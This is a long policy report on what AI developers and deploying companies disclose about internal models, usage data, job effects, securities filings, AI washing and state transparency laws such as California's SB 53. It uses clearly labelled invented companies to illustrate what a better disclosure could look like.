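Anthropic's August risk report also covered an unreleased model that the company called only "Model 2". According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic had kept Model 2 internal. It might have been too specialized to sell or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might have worried that it would speed up others.

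AI developers could begin routinely keeping their best models for internal use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the companies had models far more powerful than those they had released and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many employees hold each view. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

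OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

Mills also describes how a company might earn money from a model it doesn't release, by offering products for business, science or mathematics that draw on the model's abilities. Suppose Larkfield did this with a model that designs new materials. A manufacturer would buy the designs and might never learn which system had produced them. Larkfield's acceptable use policy would be nearly irrelevant, because Larkfield would be the model's only user.

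Outsiders may hear about an unreleased model only through its results. For example, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof showed how capable the model was, but not what else the company was using it for.

In October 2026, the policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the proposal would give Washington a closer look at this work while a task force under former SEC chairman Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. In an August blueprint, ARI had outlined a similar requirement for companies to report to the federal government every quarter and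 after any material change. ARI wanted these reports so that officials setting safety standards would not miss advances from automated research.

The reports ARI proposes in its August blueprint would be confidential, which largely answers Anthropic's worry about helping competitors. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that companies also share information about trends and risks with the public. Without some public version, customers and employees could still find out only through a leak that a company had decided to keep its best model for itself.

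## What have developers published about effects on work and society?

Outsiders know little about how developers use their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about how everyone else uses them. OpenAI has also tested how well models do paid work, and executives at several companies have predicted how AI will affect jobs. These sources support different conclusions. Usage data show which tasks people give a model, but not whether anyone lost work as a result. Even if a test shows that a model does a task as well as a professional, employers may not use it. Forecasts also depend on assumptions about how fast employers will adopt AI and where displaced workers will go.

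### What people do with Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's main publication on use is its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. For the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition had covered a single week. In its chat and Cowork products, about 35 percent of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half were personal at weekends. Conversations most often produced explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent).

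Anthropic also measured how much people let Claude decide. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programmers, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. People can therefore share the same task with Claude or hand it over entirely, and which they do seems to depend more on the product than on the underlying model.

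Anthropic linked usage data to a survey for the first time, covering about 9,700 users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, and 38 percent of those gave AI as a reason (about 4 percent of all respondents). Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60 percent.

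In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic says it can't rule out that this is because enthusiasts delegate more. The survey would also miss people who don't use Claude, such as a translator whose former clients now use it instead. The respondents weren't representative of the workforce either, since about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent were women.

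OpenAI published its best-known study, "How People Use ChatGPT", in September 2025. In *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI described it as the largest study of consumer use to date. About 73 percent of messages in July 2025 were probably unrelated to work, up from about half in June 2024, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Work messages more than tripled over that period, but other messages grew about eightfold.

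OpenAI now updates its figures in a series called Signals. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) added data by country. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. OpenAI presents this as part of a shift "from asking to doing", but comparing use at work with use outside it doesn't show a change over time.

Neither series shows whether using AI helped people. For example, Anthropic found that requests for emotional support, medical answers and investment advice rise at weekends, but it did not establish whether the advice was sound.

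### How the companies classify private conversations

The companies produce these figures without having staff read users' conversations. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter to a client. Software removes personal details such as the client's name. An AI model then attaches labels from a fixed list, such as "work" and "writing", and researchers count the labels.

OpenAI uses a small model, GPT-5 mini, to label conversations, according to its *Download data and methodology* (2026). The company checked the model's accuracy by comparing its labels with human judgments on a public set of conversations that users of another chatbot had agreed to share. Anthropic (2026) explained in its January edition that it has Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts.

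This protects privacy reasonably well, but it misses several things that matter for judging effects on work:

- **The user's job.** The labels describe the task. If a nurse asks for help with a computer program, the conversation may count toward programming.
- **What happens next.** The transcript ends before the user sends the letter, and long before an employer decides to hire one fewer assistant.
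- **Much business use.** OpenAI's main Signals data leave out accounts that organizations manage, although businesses now provide more than half of its revenue. It publishes separate data on those customers. Anthropic counts traffic from other companies' software only if it comes directly to Anthropic, so it misses customers who reach Claude through a partner's cloud service.

Leaving out partner sales could greatly distort a developer's published usage figures. If insurance work made up 5 percent of the conversations a developer can see and 30 percent of an equal number that go through partners, the true share would be 17.5 percent, more than three times the published one. Anthropic's most detailed findings cover chat and Cowork, but about 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use.

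Comparable data from other leading developers are harder to find. Edlich and Slok (2026) write in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that new data from Anthropic, Microsoft and the payments company Ramp make it possible to measure where people actually use AI. In the 2025 transparency index, Google, Meta and xAI earned no point for classifying use, though they may have published other research on work. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba and other leading Chinese developers publish anything similar. Developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies of models such as Llama.

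### Can models do paid work?

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Its researchers started with the nine industries that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each, they chose the occupations that consist mainly of knowledge work and have the highest total earnings. The list includes lawyers, software developers, customer service representatives and registered nurses. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) say in *GDPval* that the test covers most of the work activities that the US Labor Department lists for these occupations.

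The preprint *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on 1,320 tasks based on real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. It reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and that an average task takes an expert seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

In OpenAI's first results, which covered 220 tasks, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which did at least as well as the expert just under half the time. OpenAI therefore published a result in which a rival's model beat its own. The scores are out of date because current models are much more capable, but the method is still useful.

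OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that models finished the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. It acknowledged that this left out the time people spend checking and correcting the work. Including that time can greatly reduce the time saved. For example, a task might take an expert seven hours, and checking the model's attempt might take one. If half the attempts are unusable, the expert spends an average of 4.5 hours per task (one hour checking and 3.5 hours redoing work), which is about 1.6 times as fast as working alone.

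GDPval also gave the models clear instructions, the necessary files and a single attempt. OpenAI says that a lawyer may first have to talk to a client to learn whether a brief is needed. A high score is good evidence that a model can produce a document, but much weaker evidence that it can do the whole job.

### What executives have predicted

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made the best-known forecast. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He also said developers had a duty to be honest about what was coming. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer, which would eventually reduce the need for people to write code. Sam Altman of OpenAI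 was more hopeful, writing that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable.

Anthropic's own research gave Amodei's argument little direct support at the time. As Axios noted, the research showed people using AI mainly to help with their work, not to do it for them. Amodei expected this to change within a couple of years or less. He based his argument on how much he thought the models would improve, which data on present use can't confirm or refute.

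Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* that Amodei has since changed his emphasis several times. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people might expand the remaining 10 percent and become ten times as productive. A month later he said that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

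Critics accuse Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of hype, but he has also suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue to share the gains. Anthropic would pay about $2 billion a year at its third-quarter revenue rate. Proposing a tax doesn't commit the company to paying it, so the proposal is only modest evidence that he is sincere.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more careful treatment, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model how the US economy might look at the start of 2030. They estimate the share of tasks AI affects by multiplying the share it could do by the share of those for which people use it. In their middle scenario, AI can do 30 percent of the economy's tasks and people use it for 40 percent of those, so it affects 12 percent of all tasks. They then make assumptions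 about how often AI replaces workers instead of helping them, and how hard it is for displaced office workers to find jobs in other occupations.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Change in office and professional jobs since mid-2026 | -0.5% | -3.9% | -21.5% |
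| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario produces unemployment within Amodei's range, and the result is near the bottom of it. The model doesn't distinguish junior workers from senior ones, so it provides no test of his claim about entry-level jobs. It also omits effects that could raise unemployment, such as further job losses when laid-off workers spend less.

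In the extreme scenario, total pay is about the same as it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive all the extra income. Almost nothing changes in the modest scenario. A government would therefore need to know which of the two to prepare for, but Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to any of their scenarios and say they are not predictions.

That position is reasonable for academic economists but less satisfying from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* explains that the extreme case would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. The company knows far more than the public about how quickly its own research is speeding up, so even a rough probability from it would be informative.

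### How the forecasts compare with the evidence

So far there is little sign of the unemployment Amodei predicted. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. It had not risen faster in occupations where Claude automates many tasks than in others, and McCrory didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably over the following year.

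Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found hiring of young workers had slowed in the occupations most exposed to AI. An unemployment rate can miss part of this, since graduates who stay at university because they can't find work don't count as unemployed.

AI may also be affecting pay before it affects employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's public data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people used Claude most, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among low earners and not significant among top earners. It is hard to attribute the decline to AI with confidence, because low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and might have slowed anyway.

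Anthropic's workforce may offer an early view of what happens when a company relies heavily on AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as staff used more AI agents. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers increasingly wanted autonomy and judgment rather than technical expertise. Because Anthropic has been growing fast, the number of junior jobs may not have fallen, and few employers resemble an AI developer. Still, the hiring shift fits the worry about entry-level work better than the national figures do.

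The shorter end of Amodei's range has passed without a jump in unemployment, but his forecast extended up to five years, so it could still come true by May 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think it may become clear in the next year or two which path the economy is on, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

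### Who decides what the public learns?

In all these studies, the company holds the data, chooses the questions and decides what to release. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harms of AI, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, had left in September. He wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarizes WIRED's account. Sources said that at least one other member of the team had left.

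OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but added that because it puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes."

Friedlander's answer doesn't settle the matter, because a team can publish more and still hold back unwelcome findings. Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should solve problems as well as describe them, or that it should be careful about describing them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose job is to manage the company's political standing. That arrangement makes the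 allegation more plausible. But neither article names a finished study that OpenAI blocked, and several of WIRED's sources were anonymous.

Anthropic has let its economists contradict its chief executive in public, which suggests they have some freedom. But McCrory's conclusion that AI has not yet raised unemployment is also convenient for a company that sells AI to employers. The study of Anthropic's own hiring is better evidence of independence, because it drew attention to something that could embarrass the company.

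### What outside economists can see

Anyone can download the Signals data and reuse them with attribution. Public data can be useful to researchers such as Edlich and Slok, who found a possible effect on wages in Anthropic's figures. But outsiders who have only a company's totals can't check whether it classified the conversations correctly.

OpenAI offered economists closer access in June 2026, when it invited them to propose projects for its Economic Research Exchange. OpenAI (2026) says the exchange should produce "credible, independent evidence" about AI's effects. The company published its first list of participants in August. According to its request for proposals, OpenAI selects the projects, partly by their relevance to its own team's priority questions, and won't share conversation data "under any circumstances".

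OpenAI's refusal to hand over private conversations is sensible. Choosing projects by the company's priorities is harder to defend if the aim is independence, because a study of whether ChatGPT puts people out of work might never rank highly. OpenAI also mentions "review processes" in the announcement without explaining whether it can delay or block an unwelcome result. An outside panel could choose the projects, and OpenAI could promise in advance to let researchers publish whatever they find once it has checked for private information.

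Anthropic also funds outside research. It asked 18 economists, including Cunningham, to comment on a draft of its scenarios, changed the model in response to some of their criticisms, and published others it had not resolved. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible. Inviting and publishing criticism is good practice, though commenting on a draft is very different from checking the data behind it.

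### A usable statement about one occupation

Schools and unions need more specific information than a national scenario. Anthropic comes closest to providing this with an example of a nurse's working day. It suggests AI may take over recording patients' vital signs and ordering supplies, and may help draft discharge instructions. AI can't bathe a patient, and nurses may gain new tasks such as checking an AI's proposed care plan. The example explains how a job might change but includes no hours, dates or numbers of jobs.

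Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, sells software that drafts hospital nurses' records. A nurse works 36 hours a week and spends eight of them on records. The software saves four of those hours, but checking its drafts takes one, so the nurse saves three hours, or 8.3 percent of the week. In a hospital with 600 nurses, this adds up to 1,800 hours a week, the working time of 50 nurses.

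The hospital could employ 50 fewer nurses, or the same nurses could spend more time with patients. Larkfield can't tell which from its usage data, but it can ask its customers. Its statement might read:

| What readers need | Larkfield's entry for US hospital nurses |
|---|---|
| Present use, including sales through partners | 4% of nurses use the software |
| Tested ability | Independent nurses found no important error in 92% of records |
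| Time saved after checking | 3 hours in a 36-hour week |
| Customers' plans | They intend to use a fifth of the saved time to reduce staff |
| Expected use | 30% of nurses by the end of 2028 |
| Forecast for jobs | 0.5% to 2.5% fewer than without the software |
| Confidence | 80% that the result will fall in this range |
| What would change the forecast | Hospitals being allowed to rely on records that no nurse has checked |

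The forecast follows from the other rows. At 30 percent use, nursing jobs would fall by 2.5 percent if hospitals turned all the saved time into job cuts, and by 0.5 percent if they did what they told Larkfield. Larkfield should update the statement every year and print its old forecasts beside the results, so that readers can judge how much to trust the next forecast.

This is more demanding than the benefits assessment in the transparency index, which doesn't cover harm, but a company could include it in its public benefit report. If Larkfield's lawyers objected to the forecast, Larkfield could still publish the first four rows, which contain facts it already has or can collect. A nursing school could see from the full statement that even the highest estimate gives it little reason to cut places, and that it should teach students to check records drafted by AI. Before the hospital buys the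 software, a nurses' union could start bargaining over the three hours.

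## What do companies that deploy AI disclose?

Deployers, the companies that use AI in their own products or operations, hold much of the information that workers and the public need. For example, a developer can estimate how many hours its software saves a nurse, but the hospital decides whether to cut jobs as a result. Many deployers are publicly traded and must report to investors. These companies mention AI in their filings far more often than they did a few years ago, but they seldom explain what their systems do, what has gone wrong or whose jobs have changed.

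### Announcements of significant events

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks (notices of significant events) that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. The filings almost exclusively concerned commercial ventures, such as licensing a model, buying computing power or reselling another company's product, and rarely covered safety problems.

The researchers used a small OpenAI model to sort the filings by tone. Of the 7,440 with enough readable text, it rated 67 percent positive, 18 percent negative and 15 percent neutral. The share that warned about AI may be well below 18 percent, because a filing can also be negative for other reasons, such as bad news about sales.

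Most of the filings came under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all category. Strauss and colleagues think this shows that companies don't know where to report AI events. But product announcements belong under Item 8.01 anyway, so the count is weak evidence of confusion.

The largest technology companies, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, filed only 56 of the 8-Ks, less than 1 percent. This follows from the materiality test, since a $50 million AI contract could transform a small company but make no visible difference to Amazon. Strauss and colleagues conclude that investors need to read these companies' annual reports to learn how they use AI.

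### Annual reports that name AI as a risk

Among the large US companies in the S&P 500, the share that disclose AI as a risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 83 percent in 2025, according to *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* by The Conference Board, a business research group. An earlier Conference Board count put the 2025 figure at 72 percent. The group's definition of AI includes robotics and automation (Fortune, 2025), so some of these disclosures may have little to do with frontier models.

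The share is lower when smaller companies are included. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from US public companies and found that 4 percent of companies named AI as a risk in their reports for 2020 and 43 percent did for 2024. About a quarter of companies in 2024 mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some were probably worried about other people's AI, such as a competitor's product or a hacker's tools.

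Companies disclose less about who oversees these risks. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) summarizes a review by ISS, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes. Only 245 of more than 3,000 US companies disclosed any board role in overseeing AI.

### How specific are the warnings?

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to grade annual reports from companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2 percent of the reports named AI as a risk, up from 2.8 percent in 2020. Only 4.3 percent of all the 2025 reports had a substantive passage, meaning one that explained how the harm could happen and gave concrete details such as controls, named systems or measurable targets. Most of the other reports that named AI as a risk mentioned an area, such as regulation, without explaining it.

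The grading behind the 4.3 percent figure is somewhat harsh. Each report received the grade that most of its passages on AI risk earned, so one detailed paragraph among several vague ones wasn't enough to make a report substantive. Even so, among reports that named an AI risk, the share graded substantive stayed at around 10 percent from 2023 to 2025, while the number of warnings rose sharply.

Companies also now devote a smaller share of what they write about AI to systems they actually use. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) compared S&P 500 companies' filings from 2017 to 2022 with those from 2023 to 2025. AI-related passages per filing increased 6.3-fold, but passages describing a system the company was already using increased only 3.3-fold, so their share of all AI passages fell from about 26 percent to 13 percent. Companies did report more use than before, which gave investors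 some information, but investors had to find it among a much larger number of general remarks.

### Do companies warn about the harms that occur?

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. It sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had named the relevant type before the incident or in its next report.

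In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm Alphabet had already warned of in its filings. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet did not name that type of harm in its filings before or after the incident.

For half of the incidents, companies never named the type of risk involved. They named it for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. The materiality test would produce roughly this pattern, since no particular person can sue over damage to public debate. But the researchers saw only the filings, not what each incident cost, so they can't tell whether companies left out harms that investors should have known about.

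Companies that only deployed an AI system had named the type of risk beforehand in 24 percent of incidents, compared with 58 percent for companies that provided the system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. These warnings can fail to cover problems specific to AI, such as a supplier changing a model without telling its customers.

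By this measure, disclosure is improving quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type a company never named fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. However, a company could score perfectly by listing all 24 types in vague language. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, and they revised their warnings to mention what had happened after only about 1 percent.

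### Efficiency for the company, silence about the staff

*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, reviews the latest financial, sustainability and AI reports available in July 2025 from 25 technology companies and 25 other companies. The paper is from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded.

| Topic covered in any formal report | Technology companies | Other companies |
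|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking the law or being held liable | 88% | 80% |
| AI making the business more efficient | 80% | 80% |
| Bias and fairness | 80% | 48% |
| Environmental harm from AI | 48% | 12% |
| Effects on the workforce | 44% | 20% |
| Risks from suppliers' use of AI | 28% | 12% |
| Concerns raised by people outside the company | 12% | 8% |

Four in five of the non-technology companies reviewed wrote that AI helped their business, but only one in five discussed its effects on jobs. These figures are on the high side because the reviewers counted brief mentions and borderline cases. They found almost no numbers about AI's effects on people. They also withheld the companies' names, so readers can't check individual results.

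Risk factors contain even less about jobs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI warnings of 50 US companies closely and found none about AI displacing workers. Only 18 percent of the companies in the Partnership on AI review covered workforce effects in their financial reports.

### From a boilerplate sentence to a useful disclosure

In July 2026 the nonprofit published draft guidance, Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), for companies that develop or use AI. It has four parts, which follow the structure of existing sustainability reporting standards:

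- **Governance:** how the board and executives oversee AI, and who is accountable for the results.
- **Strategy:** how AI affects the company's business and finances, how it affects people and the environment, and what those people think about it.
- **Impact, risk and opportunity management:** how the company finds, ranks and deals with AI's effects.
- **Metrics and targets:** how the company measures those effects, and what it is aiming for.

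The draft includes questions about what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses, such as employment decisions, and how contracts divide liability between a company and its suppliers.

Jaworski and Sutton give this example of boilerplate: "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business." Suppose an invented home insurer, Merrow, printed that sentence in its annual report. Merrow has $3 billion in annual revenue and one large office in New York, and it uses software from Larkfield AI, the invented developer from earlier sections, to decide claims. It could replace the sentence with the following:

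| Part | Merrow's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Governance | The board's risk committee reviews the claims system every quarter. The head of claims loses part of the annual bonus if errors exceed our target. |
| Strategy | Larkfield's AI decides 300,000 of our 500,000 claims a year. If it failed, our staff could handle only half the usual number. We have cut claims jobs from 1,000 to 850, with 60 layoffs and 90 vacancies left unfilled, and expect to cut 100 more by the end of 2028. Customers told us they want to know when AI has refused a claim. |
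| Management | The AI refuses 30,000 claims a year. Our staff recheck a random 1,000 of them, and any customer can have a person review a refusal within ten days. |
| Metrics and targets | Of the refusals we rechecked, 4% were wrong. We aim to reduce this to 2% by the end of 2027. |

A reader can now work out that the system wrongly refuses about 1,200 claims a year. At an average of $5,000 each, Merrow's customers would lose $6 million if nobody corrected the mistakes. The losses would be serious for those 1,200 households but equal only 0.2 percent of Merrow's revenue, so its lawyers might reasonably decide that investors don't need to know about them.

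The recommendations leave that question open because they let each company use the definition of materiality that already applies to it. Merrow should include the error rate if it reports on its effects on society as well as its finances, but if it reports only to investors, it could leave the number out and still follow the recommendations. Publishing the number could lead customers to sue, which gives Merrow a good reason to keep its original sentence.

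### AI washing

Companies also mislead investors by overstating how much or how well they use AI, which is called AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements over such claims with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 between them.

Fortune (2024) reported that Delphia had claimed its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Delphia told clients that the system learned from their own data, such as their spending and social media activity, but the SEC found that no such data went into its investment decisions. Delphia's share of the penalty was $225,000, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

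A later case involves a private company, which the rules against fraud also cover. In April 2025, US authorities charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. According to State of AI's *AI-Washing Liability*, they allege that he claimed automation rates above 90 percent while hundreds of contract workers in the Philippines and Romania did the work.

Misleading claims can also be about the business instead of the technology. In August 2026, the SEC filed settled charges against a start-up over alleged misstatements about its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026).

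These cases punish false statements, so a cautious company can protect itself by being vague. The SEC may look harder at omissions. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, has said that staff are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. But the SEC has no specific rule on what a proper AI disclosure contains. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* notes that the earlier staff guidance on AI was not a Commission rule.

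### What employers say when they cut jobs

Since March 2025, New York's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation was a reason. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and Bloomberg reported that none had ticked the box.

In layoff announcements, US employers cited AI for about 55,000 job cuts in 2025, or roughly 5 percent of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers may prefer to credit AI when talking to investors, who like efficiency, and to avoid mentioning it on government forms.

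It can also be hard to tell what caused a layoff. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would probably shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October, he said AI wasn't really driving them, at least not yet. Both statements could be true. A company might also cut staff to pay for AI computing power, and it's unclear whether that counts as automation.

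New York's form also misses many lost jobs. An employer generally has to file for a mass layoff only if it lays off at least 250 people at one site, or at least 25 who make up a third of the staff there. Merrow would not have to file for its 60 layoffs in an office of more than 1,000 people, or for the 90 jobs it left unfilled.

A federal bill would cover more of these cases. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. The department would publish the results. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early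 January 2027.

If the bill passed, Merrow would have to report all 150 lost jobs, provided it was listed and accepted that AI was the cause. Merrow would still judge the cause itself, so the bill could have the same problem as New York's box.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can ask for more disclosure by putting a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and to disclose any ethical guidelines they follow. The proposal won 37.5 percent of the vote at Apple and 43.3 percent at Netflix. That December, a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how it obtains data to train its AI won about 36 percent of the vote.

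Management opposed all three. Apple argued that the request was so broad that it could force the company to reveal strategic plans and help its competitors. This objection is fair when applied to details of unreleased products, but much weaker against a request for ethical guidelines, which Apple could publish without revealing what it plans to sell.

None of the proposals passed, and such votes are usually advisory, so the companies could have ignored them anyway. But more than a third of the vote is a lot for a proposal that management opposes, and it suggests that some large investors also find current reporting inadequate.

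SEC staff used to review companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2025, they announced that they would stop giving a view on most of these requests for the season ending in September 2026. A shareholder who thought a company had wrongly excluded a proposal about AI might therefore have had to go to court.

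## What does the law require, and what would proposals add?

California has required frontier developers to publish certain information since January 2026, New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Lawmakers wrote all of these rules mainly to prevent disasters, so a developer can comply without publishing its revenue or estimating how many jobs its products will replace.

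### California's SB 53

SB 53 grew out of the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues, after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Analysts at the California Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When one of them releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. Most of the basic items are practical details, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Two concern use:

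- "The intended uses of the frontier model."
- "Any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses of the frontier model."

The first is the law's most direct requirement about commercial plans, but the law doesn't define "intended uses". A developer could probably comply with a phrase as broad as Meta's "commercial and research use" for Llama 4. If Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, built a model mainly to replace call-center staff, it could accurately describe the intended use as "customer support". Developers can also put the statement in a system card, so they may not have to write anything new.

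SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban covers misleading statements about what a model is for, although general consumer protection law might.

The report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company that keeps its best model for its own research therefore doesn't have to tell the public what the model is for. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. They also don't have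 to cover the wider use of AI in research that the advocacy group ARI wants companies to report.

The law covers few effects on society, as its definition of catastrophic risk shows. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Job losses don't count, however many there are. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so developers don't have to assess the lawful military uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about.

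Whistleblower protection has similar limits. It covers employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. It would not protect someone who revealed that a developer had shelved its forecast of job losses.

Developers can black out trade secrets in what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years. These rules are a useful safeguard for safety information, but they do little to bring out commercial information that the law never required developers to publish.

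### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's law, including the duty to state a model's intended uses. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident.

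New York also requires large developers to register with the state and disclose who owns them. This helps officials see who stands to profit from a developer, but not how the developer plans to make money.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the audits begin in 2028.

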